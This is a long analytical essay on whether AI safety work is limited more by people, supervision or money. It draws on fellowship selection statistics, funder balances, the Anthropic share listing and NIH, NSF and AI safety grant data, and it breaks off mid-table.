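Selection can improve average performance and still reject many good people. Suppose application scores explain a quarter of the variation in performance among all applicants, and scores and performance are both normally distributed. If MATS admitted the top 126 of its 2,203 applicants by score, those admitted would, on average, perform about one standard deviation better than the average applicant. But if you randomly picked one admitted applicant and one of the next 63, the rejected applicant would perform better about 41% of the time.

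Noisy selection explains why capable people get rejected, but not why posts stay empty, since an employer that chose at random would still fill its posts. Posts stay empty if uncertainty makes employers more cautious. The interviews from late 2025 suggest that this happens at some organisations. MATS found that organisations rely heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trust, because they have too little supervision to risk a bad hire. Scarce supervisors, high standards and noisy selection may therefore reinforce one another.

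### Pay, location and citizenship

Some vacancies stay open because the right people can't or won't take the job. Pay may be too low, perhaps because it is only slowly catching up with demand. If so, we would expect organisations to find suitable candidates who turn down their offers.

Location matters most in governance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington to work on American policy, and live in Brussels to work on European policy. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. More applicants from other countries don't help fill such a vacancy, however capable they are. Where these requirements limit hiring, organisations should receive few eligible applications, and posts that allow remote work should fill faster than similar ones that don't.

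### Appeals for talent and mass rejection

Many applicants complain that the field keeps asking for more people and then rejects almost everyone who applies. Some conclude that AI safety has plenty of people but too few paid positions.

Applying also takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) includes a first-hand account of an application to MATS that took 22 hours, including 13 on forms for particular mentors, and didn't lead to an offer. If 800 people each spent 20 hours competing for 126 places, they would use about eight years of full-time work between them. This time is almost entirely the applicants' own, so the programme has little reason to reduce it.

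Employers reply that they need experienced people who can work independently, and that most applicants are newcomers who would take up the time of their few senior staff. This is a good answer if the market consists of two separate groups, as in the Beveridge curve example. It also supports 80,000 Hours' advice to name the specific skill that is missing.

The reply is less convincing when the rejected applicant has 20 years of experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes senior operations staff as scarce, but also says that moving from business into AI safety at that level can take "insane amounts of effort". If experienced people want to join and organisations want experienced people, a shortage of people can't be the whole explanation. Either these applicants lack something the organisations need, or the organisations fail to recognise what they offer.

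### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in data that organisations could collect.

| Explanation | Time to fill | Offers declined | Narrowly rejected applicants | Posts never advertised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few supervisors | Long for seniors, short for juniors | Few among juniors | Do well if someone has time to supervise them | Many, mostly junior |
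| Too few experienced generalists | Long for senior operations posts | Some, as employers compete for the same people | Struggle in these roles even after months of learning | Many, waiting for operations staff |
| Standards too high | Long at most levels | Few | Do work worth more than its cost | Few |
| Noisy selection | Short, unless employers become cautious | Few | Do about as well as people who just got in | Few |
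| Pay or location | Long where pay is low or the location is fixed | Many, if pay is the problem | Reveal little, since the best candidates declined or never applied | Few |

The time taken to fill posts at each level of seniority is probably the easiest data to collect. Organisations already know when they advertised each post and when someone accepted it, and they could include the posts they gave up on. Long searches for senior staff would support the first two explanations, but they could also mean that employers expect too much of senior candidates.

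Tracking what rejected applicants go on to do would help most in judging standards and selection. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker with 584 entries on former fellows' papers and citations. Collecting the same data on people who narrowly missed a place would allow a comparison, though fellows may publish more because of the programme itself. One way around this is to compare rejected applicants who join another fellowship with its other fellows. A better test would give a few places by lottery to people just below the usual standard and have mentors rate all the fellows without knowing who got in by lottery.

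Posts that organisations never advertise are the hardest to count because nobody records them. Someone would have to ask managers how many juniors they would hire with more money for salaries, and how many with both the money and another supervisor. If a group would hire nobody with an extra $500,000 but four people if a supervisor also joined, it is short of supervision, even though it has no junior vacancies.

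## What unspent money reveals

The earlier field with 60 seniors had $12 million left over, so by complementary slackness another dollar would have added nothing to its output. The same reasoning can fail for real funders, because a foundation may have billions of dollars in the bank while the causes it supports could still use more money.

The example covered a single year, but real funders can save. Suppose the field keeps its $12 million, and next year it has 100 seniors and a new budget of $60 million. The new budget alone would give an output of about 333. The savings raise this to about 373, so each $1 million saved adds 3.33. Another $1 million this year would also add 3.33 to next year's output, even though the field has no use for it yet. But if the field has only 70 seniors next year, seniors will still be the only limit, and the savings will still add nothing.

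Let w₁ be the shadow price of $1 million this year, w₂ its shadow price next year and i the return on investments. For a funder who is right to save some money,

w₁ = (1 + i) × w₂

A saved dollar is worth whatever it will achieve later, which could be a lot or nothing. We can't determine which from the balance alone, so we need to know why the money hasn't been spent.

| Why the money is unspent | Value of giving the funder another dollar |
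|---|---|
| Better projects may appear later | Positive if they do appear |
| The funder may lose its income | Positive, since money would be worth a lot after a collapse |
| The funder has promised it to grantees | Unclear, since none of this money is spare |
| A rule limits spending each year | Positive, but mostly delayed |
| Nobody has had time to assess the projects | Close to zero until the funder has more staff |
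| The law limits what the money can buy | Possibly zero, even if unrestricted money is valuable |

### Endowments, budgets, grants and promises

An *endowment* is money that a funder means to spend over many years. A funder with $10 billion that earns 5% a year and wants to spend everything within 20 years can give away about $800 million a year. After the first year it still has about $9.7 billion, however good its projects are. Good Ventures has a similar plan. Its founders want to spend their fortune within their lifetimes. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger (2025), who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that Good Ventures' giving was approaching the level this requires. He called it an open question whether Good Ventures should spend much faster because of AI. The answer depended partly on whether Coefficient Giving could find good projects that could use the money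 quickly.

Money left over from an *annual budget* is better evidence that something else is scarce, because the funder had already decided to spend it that year. The evidence is stronger for a government institute that must return whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the financial year. If it has money left over, another dollar would be worth nothing to it, although the cause might be slow purchasing or a cap on salaries rather than a lack of good research.

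Grantees also hold money they have received but not yet spent. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. If Epoch received it all at once and spent it evenly, it would still have about $45 million after a year, but would need that money for the next two years' costs. Multi-year grants also make a funder's annual totals hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, so a total of grants committed in 2026 includes money for work that Redwood will do later.

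Finally, donors may have promised money that they can't yet give. Nobody can hire a researcher with it today, so it isn't evidence of whether money is scarce now, but it can affect how funders should use the money they already have.

### Spending rules and slow assessment

American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and some pay out little more. Adding $1 million to the endowment of such a foundation increases this year's grants by only about $50,000, whereas giving the $1 million directly to a project provides the full amount.

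*Donor-advised funds* have no minimum annual payout. A donor puts money or shares into an account, takes the tax deduction immediately and chooses the recipients later. According to Fortune (2026), these accounts hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. The rate varies widely between accounts, because some donors empty theirs within a few years and others leave the money there for life.

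Money can also sit unspent because assessing projects takes time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its 2026 grant rounds between April and July, and Manifund lists the Fund's recommendations as due between September and November. This delay leaves money in the account for months even if the funder intends to spend it all.

The problem is more serious when a funder has too few staff to get through its projects. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". The post was a job advertisement, so Muehlhauser had a reason to stress the shortage. But if he is right, Coefficient Giving could achieve a great deal more that year with another grantmaker and almost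 nothing more with another dollar.

The writer Scott Alexander found this confusing, and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good group might still have a funding gap because it wants money from other funders, has found new uses for money since its last grant, or is waiting for Coefficient Giving to assess it. He also said that a group's extra projects might do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving could achieve with the money elsewhere.

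These reasons have different implications for donors. If a group is waiting for an assessment, a donor who already knows its work can give without waiting for one, and the donation may be very valuable. A donation may also be very valuable if the group wants to depend less on its main funder. If the group's extra projects are relatively weak, Coefficient Giving is holding its unspent money for something better, and the donor may want to look for better projects too. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, so it's unclear from the exchange how much of the $50 million would have been well spent.

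### Reserves and the collapse of FTX

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and AI safety was one of its main causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Some people had already left their jobs to start projects that relied on the fund, and they now had to compete for much less money.

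A reserve can be valuable even if its owner will probably never need it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported getting an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would personally have guessed higher.

Suppose the field with 60 seniors has a 10% chance of losing 80% of its $60 million budget. If it had only $12 million left, money would be its only limit, and another $1 million would be worth 6. Each $1 million in reserve therefore has an expected value of 0.6, although it adds nothing in a normal year.

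But a reserve has to keep its value in a crash. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If the field held its $12 million reserve in AI companies' shares, an 80% fall would leave it with $2.4 million when it most needed the money. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

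Another commenter on Chen's draft suggested that money for safety might be worth much less after a crash. Slower progress would make some of the work less urgent. But a field that loses most of its experienced people may take years to replace them, so a reserve to pay their salaries could still be worth having.

Grantees can also protect themselves by having several funders. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the head of an animal welfare charity as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders offers less protection if they all own similar shares.

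### Current spending on AI safety

Coefficient Giving committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. Berger later called this rate of spending "too slow" and gave two main reasons. Coefficient Giving had struggled to hire qualified senior staff, and a search for an outside expert to lead the work had failed. It had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and was too slow to realise that AI progress was making such research more useful.

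Complementary slackness would have given the wrong answer here. The money was unspent because the funder's plan was not the best one available, at least in hindsight. The hiring problem suggests that grantmakers were scarce, but the funder had also misjudged what the money could achieve. An outsider who saw only the unspent money couldn't have told the shortage from the misjudgment.

Spending has since risen quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to commit over $1 billion that year. Muehlhauser had predicted in May that Good Ventures would make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, with more coming from other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises.

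Some of this growth came from hiring more grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. A funder that triples its commitments in a year isn't short of money in the ordinary sense. But its 2024 balance still had value, since much of it could have paid for good work earlier.

### The Anthropic stock market listing

Much more money may be on the way. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each has about 240 million shares, so at $83 the pledge is worth about $112 billion. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on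 the latest private price. The total rose by about $32 billion while the pledged percentage stayed the same.

The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when, and can't sell or give away most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. Most other holders have to wait up to 180 days, until about May 2027.

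About half of Anthropic's staff also take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches each share they pledge with up to three more. The pledged and matching shares were worth about $76 billion when the shares traded at $95.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, but this may do little for AI safety groups. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic will continue its safety research inside the company and wants the fund to allow other kinds of giving, such as help for workers affected by AI.

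### How much of the money will arrive

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger puts the assets behind such giving at perhaps $400 billion, about half of it held by the OpenAI Foundation. Berger thinks it reasonable to expect donors to spend about 10% of this, or $40 billion, a year, but warns that the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

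Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, is more doubtful. He says that in earlier waves of new wealth, even rich people usually gave away only about 1 to 1.5% a year. Wealth advisers also encourage new donors to use donor-advised funds, where the money can sit for decades. If individual donors gave 1 to 1.5% of their $200 billion a year and the OpenAI Foundation paid out 5% of its assets, the total would be about $12 to $13 billion a year, roughly a third of Ransohoff's estimate.

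Reich also says the estimate could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have good reason to spend their money before it does. Ordinary rich donors are probably a poor guide to how such people will give, so 1 to 1.5% seems too pessimistic for Anthropic's founders and staff. But these donors' beliefs don't make grants easier to find, and share prices could fall before most of the founders and staff can sell. A group that hires this year on the assumption that the full $37 billion will arrive is taking much the same risk as those who relied on FTX.

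### More money for the same number of people

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI safety received 15% of $37 billion, or about an additional $5.6 billion a year. Judging by Coefficient Giving's share of Manifund's list, the listed funders expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so philanthropic funding would roughly quadruple. With Reich's lower giving rates, the same 15% share would roughly double it.

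In the earlier example with 90 seniors and $60 million, one more senior adds 1.33 to output and another $1 million adds 3.33. If the budget doubles to $120 million while the number of people stays the same, the first $12 million of the increase raises output from 320 to 360, and the other $48 million adds nothing. One more senior would then add 4, three times as much as before.

The CES function gives a less abrupt version. Suppose people and money have equal weights and start in equal amounts, and the money buys things like computing power rather than more people. The table shows the effect of quadrupling the money.

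| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output | Value of an extra dollar, compared with before | Value of an extra person, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.16 times | 2.56 times |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 125% | 0.75 times | 1.5 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the dentist's $80,000 would achieve only what $12,800 achieves today. It would be worth paying 16 times as much as today for one more person, compared with four times as much at an elasticity of 1 and twice as much at 2.

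This also weakens the case for waiting. If a dollar will be worth only 0.16 times as much once the new money arrives, a dollar saved until then must grow more than sixfold to break even. A funder that expects plenty of money and few people should therefore spend faster now, especially on training people who can use the money later. Keeping a reserve against a crash is still reasonable, because in a crash the new money would not arrive.

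The number of people won't stay fixed. If it also quadrupled, the value of an extra dollar and the value of an extra person would both return to their original levels. Some charities are already preparing to handle more money. One of the two main goals in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) is to expand research capacity quickly so that GiveWell can direct much more funding. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

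The shadow price of money can be well above zero for donors who would also pay for vaccines or cash for poor families, even when AI safety has more money than it can use.

### Money that can't pay for lobbying

Some donors face legal limits on what they can fund, so a dollar from one donor can't always replace a dollar from another. American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, and private foundations such as Good Ventures face a tax penalty if they earmark grants for it. Groups that mainly lobby often register as a different kind of nonprofit, whose donors get no tax deduction. Some advisers to AI safety donors argue that research charities now have plenty of money while lobbying groups remain short of it.

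Suppose research charities already have all the money they can use, so another $1 million there adds nothing, while the same amount given to a lobbying group adds 4 units of value. The shadow price of money is then zero for a foundation that can fund only the charities, but 4 units per million dollars for a private donor who can fund either. Combining their money into one total would make the field look well funded and hide the best use of the donor's money.

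Restricted money can still support lobbying indirectly. If private donors currently support the research charities, the foundation can take over those costs and the donors can switch to lobbying. As long as some donors are willing to switch, the foundation's money is also worth 4 per million. In practice many won't switch, because they prefer research or because the charities want to keep several funders. Berger writes that money from Coefficient Giving's different donors is not interchangeable, and that treating it as interchangeable would do the donors a disservice.

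The Anthropic money will have similar limits. The company says it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It has separately given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards, but a group that wants strict rules for AI companies may not want to depend on one of them. Anthropic's staff could pay for lobbying themselves, but money in a donor-advised fund has to go to charitable purposes, so anyone who moves all their shares into one largely gives up the chance to use them for lobbying.

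## What rejected grant proposals reveal

Some funders have money left over, while others run out and reject good projects. A funder's rejection rate can rise for reasons other than a shortage of money, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that the funder needs more.

The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the non-medical research at American universities, made 13% more awards in 2006 than in 1997. Its rejection rate still rose from 70% to 79%, because researchers submitted 58% more proposals. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), who report these figures in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, suggest that researchers submitted more proposals because the average award had grown by 72% and a new system may have made it easier to apply. If the number of proposals had stayed the same, the rejection rate would have fallen to 66%.

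### The proposals just below the cut-off

Suppose two funders, Ash and Birch, both receive 200 proposals for $100,000 each. Each funder has $2 million, so it funds the best 20 and rejects 90%. The weakest proposal each one funds has an expected value of 1. Ash's next ten proposals are worth 0.95 each, but Birch's are worth only 0.2 each. Another $1 million would add 9.5 in expected value at Ash and 2 at Birch, although their rejection rates are the same.

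A funder's *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. If the funder must spend a fixed budget, the bar is the expected value per dollar at which the money runs out. A funder that can save money or spend it on other causes may set the bar higher and reject proposals it could afford.

Ash's rejection rate could rise to 95% in several ways, and they have different implications for donors:

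- If 200 more people apply with weak proposals, perhaps because the form has become shorter, Ash funds the same 20 projects. Another $1 million is still worth 9.5.
- If the 200 newcomers are as good as the original applicants, Ash can be choosier. Its next ten proposals are now at least as good as the weakest one it used to fund, so another $1 million is worth at least 10.
- If Ash loses half its budget, it has to reject ten projects that it would have funded. Restoring the $1 million is again worth at least 10.

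These figures assume that rejected projects don't happen. If another funder would pay for five of Ash's next ten projects, Ash's extra $1 million directly adds only five projects, worth 4.75. It also frees the other funder's money, which might do just as much good elsewhere or might go unspent.

### When rejected researchers find other money

Researchers can study the cut-off directly at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?* explains that panels of scientists score the proposals, and the agency funds them in order of score until the year's budget runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same score, so researchers can compare their later work to estimate what the grant added.

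Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison using successful and unsuccessful applications for the agency's standard research grant, the R01, from 1980 to 2000. They accounted for the applicants below the cut-off who got a grant anyway. A grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase, which implies that similar researchers published about 14 papers without it. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, who cite an earlier version of the study, the effect was larger for younger scientists.

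The effect is probably small partly because rejected applicants found other funding. Medical charities, other government agencies and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also pay for biomedical research, and someone who narrowly misses an NIH grant is probably a strong candidate for their support.

The study measures what a grant does for the person who receives it. The effect on the whole field could be considerably larger, so another $1.7 million might add more than one paper to biomedicine. If a rejected laboratory gets its money from a charity instead, some other laboratory may go without, and the comparison doesn't include the papers that other laboratory would have published. Counting papers also leaves out any improvement in their quality.

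One funder supplies more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, so a rejected applicant there has fewer other funders to apply to than one in biomedicine. A grant might therefore make more difference to its recipient, but some rejected applicants could do similar work at an AI company. Nobody seems to have compared the effects of grants in the two fields.

### How well scores predict results

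Ash and Birch knew what each proposal was worth, but a real funder has only its assessors' judgement. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) tested how well NIH scores predicted the results of about 130,000 funded grants. According to COSSA's slides on the study, *Assessing the Efficacy of NIH peer review* (2015), among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation better predicted 16% more citations and 8% more publications. The panels therefore added information that a funder couldn't have got from an applicant's CV.

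*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and reached a much less favourable conclusion, finding that the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity.

Both findings can be right, because grants vary so much in how many papers and citations they produce that a 16% difference in the average is small by comparison. If scores and productivity were normally distributed and scores explained 1% of the variation in productivity, the better-scoring of two randomly chosen grants would be the more productive one about 53% of the time.

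As with MATS's coding test, scores might predict results much better among all applicants than among the successful ones. But donors mostly need to know about proposals near the cut-off, and scores seem to predict results poorly there.

A sharp drop in scores at the cut-off can therefore overstate the drop in value. Suppose Birch's assessors scored the last funded proposal 100 and the next ten 20 each, but only a quarter of any difference in scores reflects a real difference in value. The next ten are then each worth about 80% as much as the last one funded, and another $1 million would do four times as much good as Birch thought.

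The slides also distinguish between giving the best scores to the best projects and giving them to the best projects "that wouldn't be funded otherwise". Donors should care more about the second, because a panel that is excellent at finding the best projects might still direct money to people who would have got it from someone else.

### Doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government roughly doubled the NIH budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, which is as close as science policy usually comes to a test of adding one input quickly. Adjusted for the rising cost of biomedical research, the increase was 66%. The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 it had lost about 11% of its purchasing power.

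The table uses official NIH data on R01 and equivalent grants, which Freeman and Van Reenen reprint in an appendix. Their main table gives a lower success rate for first-time applicants in 1998, but it appears to use the number of awards from 1997.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
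| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

During the doubling, awards rose by 18% and applications by 21%, so the success rate barely changed. Much of the extra money went into larger grants. The average new grant rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003. Anyone judging the shortage of money by the rejection rate alone would have concluded that the doubling made no difference.

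Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing. By 2006, the agency was making fewer of these awards than before the doubling, even though its budget was nearly twice as large in cash terms. Researchers who feared losing their laboratories also submitted more proposals. The average winner of a new grant needed 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007.

As with fellowships, repeated applications made each person's odds look worse than they were. In 2006, 23.6% of applications from previously funded researchers succeeded, but 29.5% of those researchers got a grant. Reviewers also had more proposals to read and less time to read them, because they were writing their own.

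Young researchers had the most trouble. Established scientists had used the new money to hire *postdocs*, researchers with doctorates who work on temporary contracts in someone else's laboratory, but the number of permanent posts grew more slowly. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that no more than 20–30% of the larger number of postdocs in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research. Those who got one had a worse chance of winning their first grant than first-time applicants had before the doubling.

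The doubling didn't cause all of this. The average age of a first-time recipient had been rising for decades, from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen blame a long-term change in how laboratories work, and criticise the agency for not using the extra money to counteract it.

They also found little clear evidence that the doubling had raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories had grown at a steady rate since 1999. But nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money, and the quality of the papers may have improved.

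Money grew by two-thirds, permanent posts and laboratory heads grew much less, and output didn't surge. This is roughly what we would expect if those posts and laboratory heads were strong complements to money, but there are other possible explanations. Some of the money may have gone into higher pay, and the sudden stop did damage of its own. Freeman and Van Reenen emphasise the speed of the change. Opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one, so the same increase spread over more years would have been less wasteful. The result is therefore better evidence against rapid, temporary increases than against spending more on research.

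### Quality, money and time

A funder's overall rejection rate includes both proposals it didn't want and proposals it wanted but couldn't afford. The National Science Foundation separated the two by counting proposals that reviewers had rated highly. It funded 76% of these in 1997 but 62% in 2006, and the highly rated proposals it declined in 2006 had asked for $2 billion. This is much better evidence of a shortage of money than the overall rate, provided reviewers didn't become more generous with their ratings.

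Small funders often also reject proposals because they can't assess them in enough depth. Scott Alexander's ACX Grants, which supports AI safety among other causes, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander explains that some of the unfunded applications had great ideas but needed a deeper assessment than the programme could give them. Other good ideas were turned down because of conflicts of interest, a poor fit with the programme's approach or its limited budget.

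More grant money would help only the applicants whom the programme had assessed and wanted to fund but couldn't afford to. Another assessor would help more with applicants who needed a deeper assessment. The 94% rejection rate doesn't show how many applicants were in each group.

A funder could estimate how many good proposals it misses for lack of time. Suppose it rejects 700 after a quick reading, then picks 50 of them at random for a thorough assessment and finds that five are above its funding bar. It has probably rejected about 70 good proposals, though with such a small sample the true number could be from about 20 to 150.

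### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the best documented of the recent AI safety funding calls. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

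The UK AI Security Institute rejected about 87% of applicants at an early stage, after checking their proposals for qualities such as relevance, feasibility and innovation. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) had allowed the institute's staff one week for this stage. If they kept to the timetable, they reviewed about 160 applications per working day, so they may have missed some good ones. But many applicants were probably new to the field, since the institute had tried to attract people from other disciplines. A short reading may also be enough to reject a proposal that has little to do with the subject.

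The later rejections look more like the result of a shortage of money. In November 2025, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving (2025), wrote that about 100 applications were "very promising" and that the project was £13–17 million short. New partners, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, then brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its grant would not change the selection process but would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support. At the average grant of about £450,000, OpenAI's money would pay for roughly 12 projects.

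However, money may not explain all 41 rejections at this stage. If Irving measured the gap from the original £15 million, funding about 100 projects would have cost £28–32 million, or roughly £300,000 each. At that price, £27 million would have paid for about 90 projects rather than 60. Either the projects turned out to cost more than expected, or the expert reviewers rejected some that had seemed promising. If cost was the reason, the fund could still have spent another £10 million or more on projects it had already assessed, but more money would have achieved much less if the reviewers found serious flaws.

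The applicants who narrowly missed out may not get another chance soon. The institute had said the next round would open in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

### Other AI safety funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its assessors for almost exactly the information that the Ash and Birch example requires. For each application, they estimate how much good additional money would do, then revise their estimates after discussing them together. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve assessors took part in 2025. The fund had planned to recommend $10–20 million in that round but recommended $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 recipients and reports that about 86% of the money went to AI.

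The funder, Jaan Tallinn, exceeded his planned budget by this much presumably because the proposals below the original cut-off were still attractive. He might also have become richer or more worried about AI. Without the assessors' estimates for the rejected applications, outsiders can't tell how quickly the value of proposals fell further down the ranking.

The assessors worked in three groups, whose recommendations often differed sharply. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, one group recommended $46,000 and another $1,561,000. The gap may exaggerate their disagreement, because one group could have left an organisation for another to fund. Even so, with different assessors, some of the 89 recipients would probably have received nothing, and some rejected applicants would have received money.

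Money, by contrast, did not limit Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research. Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with "substantially more" available if the applications were good enough. Most rejected applicants fell below the funding bar or needed more staff time than was available, so another $1 million in the budget would not have led to more grants.

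The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in smaller projects. Between 2017 and its decision to close in 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. It published lists of proposals it had narrowly accepted or rejected, changing details to protect applicants. In a 2024 list, the fund told donors that extra money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. If so, the fund was much more like Ash than Birch, but the list was also an appeal for donations.

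The fund's closure provides some further evidence. It had about $3.7 million left, roughly what it had given away in an average year. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of those running the fund, says they could spend this without significantly lowering their bar. They would be unlikely to say this if the next proposals were worth only 20% as much as the last ones funded. The post also gives a reason for rejection unrelated to quality or money. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics could create legal risks for the charity that housed the fund, and this limited which ones its managers would consider.

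*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces a successor fund that started with about $1 million. The fund's staff believe they could use several times as much well, but also argue that the field has too few organisations to absorb the coming money. These claims can both be true, because a new fund can easily find another $3 million of good small projects in a field that could not absorb another $5 billion.

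Conditions near the cut-off can also change quickly. In 2023, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that within a month or two, funders had gone from having money left over to having more promising applications than they could fund. The report relied mostly on word of mouth, but it fits what we would expect after FTX collapsed. Evidence from 2023 or 2024 about proposals that narrowly missed funding is therefore a poor guide to the value of a donation in late 2026.

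### What funders would need to publish

The most useful record would list anonymous scores for the proposals nearest the cut-off, perhaps the 20 just above it and the 20 just below. Each entry would include the amount requested, each assessor's score and the main reason for any rejection. The spread in assessors' scores would help readers judge whether a gap between proposals' average scores reflected a real difference in quality.

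Funders should also report how many different people and projects applied. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications have moved to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same pool of applications. A project that three funders reject could appear as a rejection in three sets of statistics, even if a fourth funds it. The platform could prevent this by recording each project once, along with every decision about it.

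The hardest information to collect is what happened to applicants after the decision. Funders already ask recipients for reports, but they have little contact with the people they reject. A year later, they could send both groups a short survey asking whether the project went ahead, who paid for it and what came of it. As with fellowships, a lottery would be a stronger test, here among proposals that the assessors can't rank against each other.

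The small number of AI safety researchers limits what these comparisons can show about research output. If the standard deviation of researchers' publication counts is about equal to the mean, a study would need roughly 3,200 people on each side of the cut-off, far more than AI safety has, for an 80% chance of detecting a 7% effect like Jacob and Lefgren's. But funders could learn fairly quickly whether rejected projects go ahead. If 18 of the 20 projects just above the cut-off went ahead, and only 8 of the 20 just below, that would be strong evidence that the grants made a difference and that many rejected applicants had not found other money.

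## Asking leaders and researchers what they would trade

Unlike vacancies, bank balances and rejection rates, a survey can put people and money on the same scale by asking an organisation's leader how much money would make up for losing a particular employee. The answer is a *stated trade-off*, the amount of one input a respondent says they would give up for another.

The sum that would leave the leader indifferent is the employee's shadow price in money, v/w in the earlier notation, so we are asking directly for a ratio that we otherwise have to infer.

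Suppose a leader would refuse $1 million to go without an employee who earns $150,000 a year. If the loss would last a year, that person is worth at least $1 million to the organisation, or 6.7 times their salary, which easily meets Todd's definition of a talent constraint. If the leader has allowed for the $150,000 the organisation would save, the value is at least $1.15 million, or 7.7 times the salary. But if the loss would last three years, the employee's pay over that time would be $450,000, and $1 million is only 2.2 times as much.

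A high answer can also mean that extra money is worth little to the organisation, as in the earlier example of a field with 60 seniors and spare cash. A leader who has just received a large grant may therefore give a much higher answer than before, even though the employee's work is the same.

### The surveys of 2017 to 2019

For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders in the effective altruism movement, mostly from research groups and charities such as GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It asked them to think of a typical recent hire and say how much compensation they would have needed if that person had been unavailable, to them or anyone else, for another three years.

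80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) had 37 participants and used a slightly different question. Participants now imagined that the recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. About 25 people answered each version.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
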